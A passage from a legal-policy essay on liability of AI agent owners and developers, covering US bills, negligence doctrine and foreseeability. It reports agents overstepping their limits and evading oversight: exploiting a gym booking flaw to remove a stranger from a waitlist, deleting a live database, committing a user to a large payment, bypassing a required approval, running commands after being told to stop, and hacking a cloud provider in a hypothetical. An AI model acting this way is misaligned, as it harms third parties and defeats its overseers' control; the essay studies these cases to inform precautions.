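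An owner who carelessly runs an American company's agent would normally escape liability under the Act, while a careful owner of an agent from a bankrupt supplier could be strictly liable for a defect it had no way to find. The rule helps victims get paid, but it rewards owners for choosing a solvent supplier rather than for supervising the agent. To reduce the problem with foreign developers, the bill would require them to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits before they offer a system there.

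Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. The Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. A victim could therefore probably still sue a careless owner for negligence under state law, although the owner might argue that such a suit conflicts with the Act's limits on deployers' liability.

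The bill also limits who can sue. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the clause that creates the claim lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The customer who lost a place could sue, but the fitness studio, if it were a company, might have to rely on an attorney general or on state law.

Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It has not been enacted.

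### Proposals aimed at developers

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her draft CLAIM Act in October 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Neither account mentions a new duty for owners. The draft would help third parties only by giving them a different defendant, the developer, who is probably richer than the owner.

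Another group of senators spent September negotiating a "duty of care" for AI developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Unlike the duty of care in negligence law, developers would owe this duty to a regulator. It would not by itself give an injured person a claim, and it would not apply to a business that merely used an agent.

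Although the draft is about developers, it could also weaken the law on owners. It would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on the wording, those laws might include AB 316, the California law that stops owners from blaming an agent's autonomy.

Some members of Congress prefer technical standards to liability. A House bill described in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) would have a federal agency write security standards for agents, but most organisations would not have to follow them. A Florida proposal described by Forkast would instead use the state's law on aiding and abetting against the owners, controllers and distributors of AI systems involved in crimes, and against those who profit from them. A person is normally guilty of aiding a crime only if they intended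 to help, so the plan would either apply to few owners or require a drastic change to that principle.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado came closest to imposing a general duty of care on owners. In 2024 it passed SB 24-205, which required deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. The law would have applied to an agent that rejected job applicants, but not to one that deleted a database.

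The law was unusually clear about how an owner could show reasonable care. A court would presume reasonable care if the owner had met the statute's requirements, which included a risk management programme, regular impact assessments and notices to the people affected, though the state could try to rebut the presumption. Owners also had a defence if they found a violation through testing, feedback or internal review, fixed it, and were following a recognised risk management framework. Only the attorney general could enforce the duty, so a rejected applicant could not have sued for damages under the statute.

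Owners never had to comply with the law, because the legislature postponed its start date from February to June 2026 and then replaced it in May 2026. The narrower replacement, SB 26-189, is due to take effect in January 2027. It focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable results and offering human review, and it drops the general duty of reasonable care.

### The proposals compared

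The table separates the rules for owners from those for developers where a proposal treats them differently.

| Proposal | Who is liable | Harm | Mental state or standard | Defence | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Parliament 2020, high-risk systems | Operator | Death, injury, property damage, serious non-physical harm causing financial loss | Strict liability | Force majeure | Capped compensation |
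| European Parliament 2020, other systems | Operator | Same | Presumed fault | Proof of due diligence, unknown activation or force majeure | Compensation |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, owners | Operator | Hacking damage or loss | Knowledge or recklessness; accounts differ | Lack of the required mental state | Civil liability and criminal penalties |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | Developer | Hacking damage or loss | Knew or should have known of hacking ability and lacked reasonable safeguards, or recklessness; accounts differ | Reasonable safeguards, or lack of the required mental state | Civil liability and criminal penalties |
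| AI LEAD Act, owners | Deployer who modifies or misuses the system, or stands in for an unavailable developer | Injury, property, financial, reputational and emotional harm | The developer's standard, which may be negligence or strict liability | Dismissal if a solvent developer is in court and the deployer did not modify or misuse the system | Damages and court orders; penalties in federal cases |
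| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Harm to third parties | Liability despite reasonable care | Reasonable care is not a defence | Damages |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (replaced) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Discrimination in important decisions | Reasonable care | Presumption for compliance; defence for finding and fixing violations | Action by the attorney general |

Only the European draft would have both let an injured person sue an owner under a new law and required the owner to prove it had taken care. Colorado used a similar standard but did not let victims sue under it. Under the federal bills, an owner would rarely be liable for ordinary carelessness.

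### Are new statutes needed?

The Trump administration argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, who used to lead the White House's AI policy, agrees. Stanciuc also quotes a warning from the White House's Super Intelligence Force that it would not tolerate companies that reported incidents late or failed to take responsibility.

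The case for waiting to legislate is stronger than the administration's warnings suggest. Negligence law already applies to new technology without a new statute, and a court can consider the particular agent, its permissions and what the owner knew. Legislators have to choose definitions in advance, and they often choose badly. The AI LEAD Act's definition includes software that makes or facilitates decisions using any "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)". Read literally, that could include a spreadsheet that calculates insurance premiums.

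Other opponents worry about the economy. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set American AI back. At the September hearing, Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. The economic argument is strongest against rules that expose developers to large, unpredictable damages. It is weaker against a duty for owners to take ordinary precautions, because negligence law already requires such precautions and clearer rules might make some businesses more willing to use agents.

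Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is a good objection to relying on the CFAA, but it is less convincing about civil law, where an owner who should have foreseen and prevented the harm can already be liable for negligence. The gap in civil law is wider when the owner was careful, because vicarious liability may not extend to AI agents.

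Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, took a position between the two. He told the hearing that the common law was "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations, and that state tort law and the FTC's powers could support civil cases against AI companies. But he thought agents were exposing gaps in the law on cyberattacks, largely because criminal statutes often require proof of human intent. According to LaCasse, he suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. He also proposed strict liability for serious physical injury or death linked to such an attack. Roll Call mentions strict liability only for developers, while LaCasse includes deployers, so it is unclear whether Ohm's proposal would cover owners.

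The CFAA already lets some victims sue, so a new claim would add little unless it removed or relaxed the need to prove intent. Changing that requirement is the most convincing reason for a new federal statute. Courts can decide what reasonable care means for a new kind of software, but they cannot easily drop an element that Congress wrote into a crime, and they are right to be reluctant to try.

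A statute that lets victims sue would also rely on lawsuits, and unlike a licensing scheme, it would not require the government to approve an agent before anyone used it. The administration's preference for lawsuits is therefore a weak argument against such a statute. The main disagreement is over whether courts can develop adequate rules from existing law before agents do much more damage. Bessent's principle also does not explain most of the owner's responsibility, because a hospital or a gym customer did not build the agent.

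Waiting for courts has drawbacks. Small losses rarely justify a lawsuit, large cases often settle before a judgment, and a ruling about OpenAI's test environment may offer a hospital very little guidance on supervising its own agent. Most of the federal bills would not give the hospital much guidance either, because they concentrate on what developers must do. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

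## What would count as reasonable steps?

Until a court or legislature is more specific, a hospital that deploys an agent has to work out for itself what reasonable care requires. Negligence law offers a general method, and several incidents in 2026 showed which precautions would have helped. Government agencies have also begun to publish advice.

### Weighing a precaution against the risk

American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose and sunk while nobody was aboard, and Hand's court had to decide whether its owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. Hand reasoned that this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

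Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it is more accurate to compare the burden with the reduction in expected loss:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here P₀ is the probability of harm without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it. In an invented example, a firm's agent has a 2% chance each year of wrongly deleting a client's records, which would cost the client $50,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a year. If an employee has to approve every deletion, the chance falls to 0.5% and the expected loss to $250. The approval step reduces the expected loss by $750 a year and costs $200 in staff time, so omitting it is negligent.

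The firm could also pay someone $30,000 a year to watch the agent all day. That would save at most the remaining $250 in expected loss, so the test does not require it. But if the agent could delete the records of a thousand such clients at once, that loss would be $250,000, and the firm should hire the watcher or reduce the agent's access.

The loss in the formula includes harm to other people, which a firm may leave out of its own calculations. The burden includes delay and lost usefulness as well as money. In practice nobody knows whether the chance of harm is 2% or 0.2%, and courts rarely do the arithmetic. The test is most useful when the burden of a precaution is so small that the exact probability hardly matters, as is the case for many precautions for agents. Courts outside America weigh much the same factors. In New South Wales, for example, the Civil Liability Act lists the probability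 and seriousness of the harm, the burden of precautions and the social value of the activity.

### Choosing the task

An owner can start by asking whether the task needs an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends considering less risky ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. In July, the Directorate (2026) separately advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to expand an agent's autonomy and access later.

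The Australian gym booking looked like a low-risk use. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, identifies the man as Andrew, an employee of an Australian AI company. He was using OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, with Anthropic's Claude as its model. Sharma describes an ordinary request to book a class, but according to 紫牛新闻's *澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the original ABC News report, Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a popular class and casually asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

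Within minutes the agent found a way to book classes far earlier than the gym allowed. It also found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a booking. It tested this by removing the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved Andrew up to third. That person was still waiting for a place in the class, although Axios' shorter account could suggest they already had one.

The wording of Andrew's request matters because nobody can reach the top of a waiting list unless everyone ahead of them leaves or loses their place. He could have asked the agent to watch for cancellations, or to tell him the options before doing anything. The likely loss was small, but either precaution would have taken only a few seconds. In his favour, he had asked a question, and most people would expect an answer before the agent acted.

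The day after the ABC report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice would not have helped Andrew much, because booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, and the danger came from what the agent could access while doing it.

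### Permissions and credentials

The directorate's July advice tells organisations to give an agent only the permissions it needs for approved tasks. The PocketOS incident shows what can happen when an agent has more. Jer Crane, the company's founder, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a staging environment, a test copy of the company's software, when it deleted the live database using a key that PocketOS had created to manage web domains.

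Crane blames the cloud provider, Railway, for not warning customers how powerful these keys were, and writes that PocketOS would never have stored the key if it had known. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab responds that narrower keys were available but concedes that the process for creating a key did not make the right choice obvious. A narrower key might not have saved the database, though. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* points out that even Railway's most limited keys could delete data in the environment they applied to, so a key for managing live domains could delete live data too. It concludes that PocketOS should have kept the key away from any "bumbling AI agent".

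Both companies had not taken cheap precautions. PocketOS could have kept the key where the agent could not read it, or run the agent in an environment with no access to the live system. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface.

PocketOS also lacked a recent backup outside Railway's storage volume. Railway had documented that wiping a volume would delete its backups, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Railway later recovered the missing data from its own systems, but before then, on the Saturday after the deletion, car rental firms that used PocketOS's software had people arriving to collect cars and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment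 histories, calendars and emails.

PocketOS was a victim of the incident, but it also owned the agent that harmed others. The rental firms could rely on their contracts with PocketOS, but a driver whose booking had vanished would have been a third party with no contract. If such a driver sued, the missing backup would probably be the hardest omission to defend. Keeping a copy elsewhere is cheap compared with the loss, and Crane himself says some customers cannot operate without his software. PocketOS's ignorance about the key is a better excuse, though a court would ask what a reasonable software company would have checked, and might expect more of a software company than of a consumer.

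### Approval for serious actions

The six cyber agencies want a human to approve high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. An American case described in Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) shows why. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and eventually spent almost 4,000 euros to attend. Requiring his approval before the agent committed him to any large payment would have delayed him by a few hours at most.

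Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask for approval before some technically risky steps, such as running a command. Yao argues that agents should also stop at points that matter legally, including large payments, irreversible changes, harm to third parties and the publication of factual claims.

An approval rule is of little use if the agent can get around it. A member of IMDA's group described an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's code but needed approval to release the fix from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a workaround and released it without his approval. PocketOS had relied partly on written rules against destructive actions, which Crane now calls "advisory, not enforcing". A payment card with a low limit, or an account without permission to delete, works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.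 A firm that could easily have set such a limit would struggle to show that written instructions were enough.

### Monitoring and records

Nobody could have stopped the PocketOS deletion by watching, because it took nine seconds. Monitoring is more useful when harm builds up slowly or the owner can reverse it. IMDA's group gave the example of a company whose agents buy goods and whose staff review the purchases once a week. If its supplier contracts allow it to cancel within a week, staff will find a bad purchase in time to cancel it.

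A weekly check would be inadequate for an agent that publishes things. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had written and posted a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. According to Yao, the agent's owner had let it blog about its work and had not read the post before it appeared. A weekly check would have found the post only after other people had read it. The owner should have reviewed posts about named people before they were published, or not let the agent blog at all.

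Records rarely prevent harm, so a claimant would usually fail to prove that better logs would have prevented an injury, and poor record-keeping is seldom negligence in itself. But logs help an owner find and repair the damage, and they can be decisive in court. Yao would require whoever controls the logging, whether developer or owner, to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, actions, approvals and permissions. If the records were missing or selective, a court could assume that the full records would have hurt that party's case.

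An explanation that an agent writes afterwards is not always accurate. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the database, it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The record of the command the agent sent to Railway is much better evidence of what it did.

### Stopping the agent and heeding warnings

An owner needs to be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. Crane mentions a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", after which the agent acknowledged the instruction and ran more commands. Ending the program or revoking its credentials would have been more reliable. Someone also has to be available to do this, so a hospital may need to name a person on each shift. Stopping an agent abruptly can also cause harm. If it is stopped halfway through updating a patient's medication list, staff need to know which changes it has already made.

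After the first warning, an owner has to do more. When Andrew learned what his agent had done, he told it to reverse the cancellation, but it could not because the booking system did check a person's identity when they joined a waiting list. He then had the agent report the flaw to the gym's software supplier. Both steps were sensible, but a reasonable owner would also make sure that the gym itself knew, since its staff might be able to restore the customer's place. If Andrew later used the same agent to book another full class, with the same access and instructions, he could hardly excuse a second removal as bad luck, because he would know that the probability of harm, in Hand's terms, was higher than he had previously had reason to think.

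Reports of other people's incidents can also count as warnings. Crane lists several earlier reports of Cursor deleting things against users' instructions and uses them to criticise its maker. A lawyer for one of his customers could use the same list to ask why PocketOS had left the agent able to reach its live data.

### Alice and the reasonable non-technical user

In the hypothetical case IMDA's group discussed, Alice took more care than Andrew. She gave her agent the details of a card with a payment limit. With each new task, she again told it to ask before serious actions and gave purchases as an example. Booking for her class opened at midnight, while the cloud company that stored her details was down for maintenance. The agent broke in, which prolonged the outage and exposed people's data, and some of those people suffered identity theft.

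The group considered what each party controlled and which measures would have been reasonable.

| Actor | Measures the group considered | What happened in the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Train the model to follow instructions, block illegal or harmful acts, disclose weaknesses | The model ignored Alice's instruction |
| Tooling provider | Keep the browser tool working properly, perhaps block sites known to be harmful | The tool worked as intended |
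| System provider | Test for disobedience and illegal acts, add safeguards if results were poor, offer approval features, disclose remaining risks | It warned users that the agent might act unexpectedly |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask before serious actions, monitor it | She gave the instruction but was asleep |
| Cloud company | Secure its systems, perhaps block agents | It had industry-standard security |

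Members of the group proposed judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user", because the system provider had marketed a general-purpose agent to the public. Her conduct would be compared with what an ordinary person without technical training would likely do. She probably met that standard, since she had no way to test whether the agent would obey her, and few people would stay up to watch it book a class. Whether anyone could have foreseen the hack is a separate question.

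The group worried that dividing users by expertise would be unwieldy, but noted that the law can vary the standard according to a person's position, as it does for executive and non-executive directors. Andrew might therefore face a stricter test than Alice because he works for an AI company. His role there would also matter, since a salesperson may know little more about agents than other consumers do.

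The system provider is in a weaker position. Its terms barred illegal uses, warned that the agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions", and made users responsible for those actions. Warning people can be part of taking care, but this warning is too vague for Alice to act on. The group acknowledged that it is hard to list every specific risk of a general-purpose agent. Still, if testing had shown that the agent tended to look for another way into a service that was down, the provider could have told her or, better still, fixed the problem. The group also feared that if every company in the chain disclaimed responsibility, users would bear all the risk.

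### Does supervision defeat the purpose?

People use agents to avoid doing the work themselves. If reasonable care meant watching every step, Alice would save little effort by having an agent book her class, and a firm would save little by replacing a clerk with one. IMDA's group acknowledged that constant monitoring would be a large burden, especially as people give agents more tasks, and that human review becomes harder to sustain as agents get faster.

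The usual reply is that owners can match oversight to risk. The group suggested that an agent could do routine, low-risk work while people review only the exceptions, and that significant decisions should require human authorisation. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and each takes a minute to check. Checking them all would take more than an hour and a half, and the reviewer would soon start approving actions without reading them. If only three are serious, checking those properly would take three minutes.

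This is a good reply to the claim that supervision is always too expensive, but it depends on identifying the serious actions beforehand. Sorting by action works better than sorting by task, because a deletion or a payment is serious whatever the task. The gym booking and PocketOS's work in its test environment both looked routine until the agent did something the owner had not asked for. The agent should not do the sorting alone, however. In the hypothetical, Alice's agent correctly classed the hack as high-impact and went ahead anyway.

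A firm can solve much of this by controlling access. If an agent's account cannot delete live data, nobody has to watch for attempts to delete it. Consumers have fewer options, because an agent with a browser can reach any site, and no consumer product has a setting that reliably separates using a site from exploiting a flaw in it. For them, graduated oversight depends heavily on the system provider recognising a dangerous step and stopping the agent there, and it would be unreasonable to expect Alice to stay awake to do this herself.

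### Setting the level of care in advance

The duty would be easier for owners to follow if they knew beforehand what it required. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care for developers, which draws on a philosophical account of how people plan together. Developers would have to build agents that confirm high-risk actions with the user, show how certain they are and where their information came from, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep reliable logs.

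Yao argues that courts could apply this standard without much technical expertise, because they would only need to check whether a product had certain features. That is an advantage over asking a jury whether a model's output was reasonable. But a product can have a feature that is useless, such as an approval box that appears so often that everybody clicks through it. A court would still have to decide whether the approval step worked when it was needed.

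The standard affects owners mainly when they switch safeguards off. Yao would let a court assign more of the blame to a user who knowingly puts an agent into autonomous mode after a specific warning about the risk. But a general permission to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse the developer if the agent invented defamatory claims about someone. This distinction seems right, and it gives owners a reason to check which safeguards they are turning off. Yao would also pair approvals with repeated checks for long-running agents, because an owner who gives permission once may not remember months later what the agent can do.

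Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, published in 2020, makes a proposal that could apply to owners more directly. The article argues that judges will have difficulty setting the right level of care for unpredictable systems, so the law should set some of it in advance. It suggests three requirements:

- monitoring that detects unusual behaviour, with a duty to inform potential victims
- an emergency brake
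- continuing support and fixes for faults that come to light

These would be "quasi-safe harbours". Compliance would remove liability under certain doctrines, such as product liability, but unlike under a full safe harbour, an injured person could still win by proving negligence. Failing to comply would create a presumption of negligence, which the claimant could use without showing that the defendant should have foreseen what the system would do.

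Suppose a hospital's agent changes the wrong patient's record. If the hospital had no monitoring, the court would presume the hospital was negligent. If it had monitoring, a way to stop the agent and up-to-date software, the patient would have to prove what else the hospital should have done, though the monitoring data might help. The hospital could set up monitoring itself, but it would depend on its suppliers for most software fixes and perhaps for the means of stopping the agent. The law would have to assign each requirement to whoever could meet it, as Rachum-Twaig intends.

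Rachum-Twaig writes in some places that non-compliance creates a presumption, which an owner could presumably rebut, and in others that failure to comply "would lead to liability". A rebuttable presumption is fairer because an owner should be able to show that a missing safeguard made no difference, as was true of the missing emergency brake in a deletion that took nine seconds.

Official guidance could gradually have a similar effect without a new liability rule. The cyber agencies' advice is not binding, but a claimant could use it to show that an owner knew, or should have known, about a precaution. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law could push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. According to the same article, norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, which makes negligence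 harder to prove.

Courts do not have to accept guidance or common practice as the standard of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time. An agent owner could likewise be negligent while doing what everyone else does. A court could also decide that official advice asks for too much. The Australian directorate's August advice recommends that individuals keep a human involved to "review, approve and monitor agent actions". Taken literally, this would require Alice to supervise everything her agent does.

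In the United States, the Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for deploying agents. According to Axios, the standards would cover how organisations verify what their agents do, test them for security and reliability, keep tamper-proof logs, and maintain a continuously updated inventory of their agents. The inventory would help a hospital that does not know how many agents its departments are using. NIST would have a year after the bill became law to produce the standards. The bill would also push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them, though they would otherwise be voluntary.

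Even voluntary standards could matter in court if they were specific. A rule that an agent must not be able to delete patient records without a named employee's approval would settle much of a dispute between a hospital and an injured patient, while "maintain human oversight" would leave almost all of it open. It would be better for compliance to create a rebuttable presumption that the owner took reasonable steps than to give complete immunity, because an agency will not anticipate every way agents can cause harm, and an owner that knows about a new danger should not be able to ignore it until the standards are updated.

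Standards for organisations would be less helpful to people like Alice, who cannot audit an agent or keep an inventory. A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner would direct the FTC to create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents and assess their security practices. If those assessments were public and easy to understand, choosing a vetted product could become one of the few precautions a court could fairly expect of a consumer.

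## Is an owner liable for behaviour nobody predicted?

An owner who skipped an easy precaution can still defeat a negligence claim if the harm was not foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person would not have anticipated harm of that kind. This defence is attractive in cases involving agents because, as Yao points out, the user may not have fully chosen the path that led to the harm, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Andrew, the Australian whose agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, could plausibly say he never imagined it would do that. Whether this helps him depends on what he needed to foresee.

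### Risk, type and manner of harm

IMDA's group distinguished the risk of harm from its type and its manner. The risk is the possibility that the agent will harm someone, and it is one factor in whether the owner owed a duty of care. The type of harm, such as financial loss or physical injury, limits the damages a claimant can recover. The manner is the particular way the harm happened, which courts generally do not require anyone to have foreseen.

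The usual authority is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 House of Lords decision. Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended in an Edinburgh street, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went to explore, a lamp fell into the hole and exploded, and one of the boys was severely burnt. He won because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burnt, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

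This rule makes sense because a precaution usually guards against a type of harm however it happens. A watchman at the manhole would have prevented burns from a spilled lamp as well as from an exploding one. Also, almost any accident is unforeseeable if a lawyer describes it in enough detail, so requiring people to foresee exactly how the harm would happen would excuse nearly every defendant.

The group applied the rule to a company that deploys a trading agent. The company might not expect the agent to steal from other users' accounts, but it would expect that an agent could lose money, at least by trading badly. On this view, the theft is an unexpected way of causing a foreseeable type of harm, so the company can be liable.

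The group admitted that the line between the type of harm and the manner in which it happens can be fine, and that "financial loss" is a very broad type. Bad trades lose money for the company or its clients, whereas the theft takes money from strangers who never dealt with the company. The precautions also differ, since a cap on daily trading losses would not stop an agent from stealing, but confining it to the company's own accounts might. The claim is much stronger if the company gave the agent access to systems it did not need, because a reasonable person would then have considered the risk to other account holders.

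Alice's case is harder. The group thought her booking agent's hack of the cloud company was arguably an abnormal and disproportionate escalation from running errands. But the escalation concerns the manner of the harm, which is not supposed to matter. Her better argument is that exposing strangers' data is a different type of harm from those a booking agent would ordinarily cause.

### Foreseeability in American courts

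According to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), American courts consider foreseeability at three stages. At the duty stage, a judge decides whether the defendant owed the claimant any care, and states differ in their approach. Oregon's courts effectively presume that harm was foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless strong policy reasons weigh against one. New York's courts look closely at the facts, which lets a judge dismiss a claim before a jury hears it.

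To decide whether there was a breach, the jury asks how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was. Nobody needs to have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

The last stage is proximate cause, which serves much the same purpose as remoteness does elsewhere. The injury must be of the same general nature as the risk the defendant created. A claim can fail because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the victim was outside the group of people at risk, or the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. American owners may therefore have a defence based on the manner of harm after all, though perhaps not a very good one. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, the case Abungu cites on this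 point, a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track until it crashed again and injured a passenger. The court still held that the injury was foreseeable.

Abungu would make it harder for developers to use unpredictability as a defence, because they chose to build unpredictable systems. A developer could use a decision tree, whose workings people can follow, but usually prefers a large neural network because it performs better. In reinforcement learning, the developer specifies what to reward and lets the model find how to earn it. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices". Under this proposal, courts would accept in advance that misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) can foreseeably injure someone. An injured person would then establish that the developer owed a duty of care without proving that the particular failure was predictable.

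This relaxed test would apply only to personal injury claims against developers. In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer might argue that nobody could have predicted the error and that it owed the patient no duty. The hospital could hardly deny a duty, since it already owes its patients a duty of care. It would have to contest breach or proximate cause, and Abungu would leave the law on both unchanged.

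Part of Abungu's reasoning also applies to owners. They do not design the model, but IMDA's group noted that any of the parties can choose how autonomous an agent is, for example by giving it a web browser. A bank that replaces a fixed script with an agent, because the agent can handle situations nobody planned for, has accepted some unpredictability for its own benefit. It would be odd to let the bank then use that unpredictability as an excuse. The argument is weaker against Alice, who had to take the agent as the system provider sold it.

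Abungu also makes the developers' choice sound easier than it is. No decision tree could book a class from a one-line request, so a developer who wanted a predictable system would have to build a different product. Abungu partly concedes this by calling the risks of these design choices inseparable from their benefits.

### Errors a user cannot see

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, is pessimistic about negligence claims against people who use AI. The article is mainly about software that advises a person, such as a diagnostic tool for doctors. Such tools are valuable because they find patterns that people miss, so a doctor often cannot tell a correct diagnosis from a mistaken one until the patient has been harmed. If it was reasonable to adopt the tool, the doctor cannot be careless for missing an error that no doctor could have detected. A court must then hold the doctor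 liable either for every such error, which would be strict liability, or for none.

People can detect some of a model's errors. Researchers who built a model to predict deaths from pneumonia found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because those patients sought help earlier and got emergency treatment, but a doctor could see that relying on it would be dangerous. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, Selbst thinks doctors would not have known how to interpret the link.

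Many of the worst things agents do are easier to recognise. Anyone can see without special training that a booking agent should not remove strangers from a waiting list, but often nobody is watching. Selbst borrows the example of a drone that was learning to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, its trainers switched it off and put it back in the middle, so it learned to head for the edge. A person at the controls would have ignored an instruction to do that, but an agent may act on its decision with nobody there to stop it.

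Selbst's dilemma is therefore less serious when the owner could have required approval or restricted the agent's access, but it remains serious when the error is hidden in work that looks right. For example, an agent that ranks thousands of job applicants could treat some unfairly for reasons no recruiter would notice. It would be hard to say what a careful employer should have done after testing the agent and deciding to use it.

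People are bad at watching a partly automated car for long periods and then suddenly taking over. According to Selbst, courts could either demand extraordinary alertness, which would discourage people from using the technology, or accept what an average person can manage, which would leave more injuries uncompensated. Owners face the same problem of attention when their agents work through the night.

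Selbst was less worried about unforeseeable types of harm. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move that no expert expected, but the move was legal. Calling in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been a different kind of surprise. Selbst thought such harm was unrealistic for single-purpose tools, but warned that it could become a problem if AI became more multifunctional and autonomous. AI has since become both, and breaking into a cloud company to book a class is more like the bomb threat than the unexpected Go move.

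### Is unpredictability itself foreseeable?

Some members of IMDA's group argued that unpredictability supports liability. Agents are well known to do unexpected things, so the unpredictability is itself foreseeable, and everyone who develops, deploys or uses an agent might be taken to have accepted the risk. Selbst had already noted in 2020 that if people know a system could do anything at all, the range of harm that counts as foreseeable may paradoxically grow.

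According to the group's paper, foreseeability would probably remain a problem unless someone defined the type of harm. This objection is strong because something could go wrong with any agent, just as it could with any employee, dog or delivery van. If that general risk were enough, owners would be liable for whatever their agents did, which would in effect be strict liability. An owner also cannot take sensible precautions against an unspecified harm. Hand's formula for weighing precautions requires a probability and a loss, and nobody can estimate either without knowing what the loss might be.

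It would be better to judge which types of harm are foreseeable by what the agent can access. An agent with a payment card could foreseeably overspend, and one that can edit patient records could corrupt them. After the incidents of 2026, a business should also expect that an agent with unrestricted internet access may enter systems without permission when something blocks its task. The harm can be foreseeable even if the business could not predict the exact method the agent would use.

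This would still leave difficult cases. Selbst quotes a hypothetical from Ryan Calo about a hybrid car that learns it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery. So it runs its engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes kill everyone in the house. Everybody knows that exhaust fumes can kill, but few people would list poisoning among the risks of a self-driving car.

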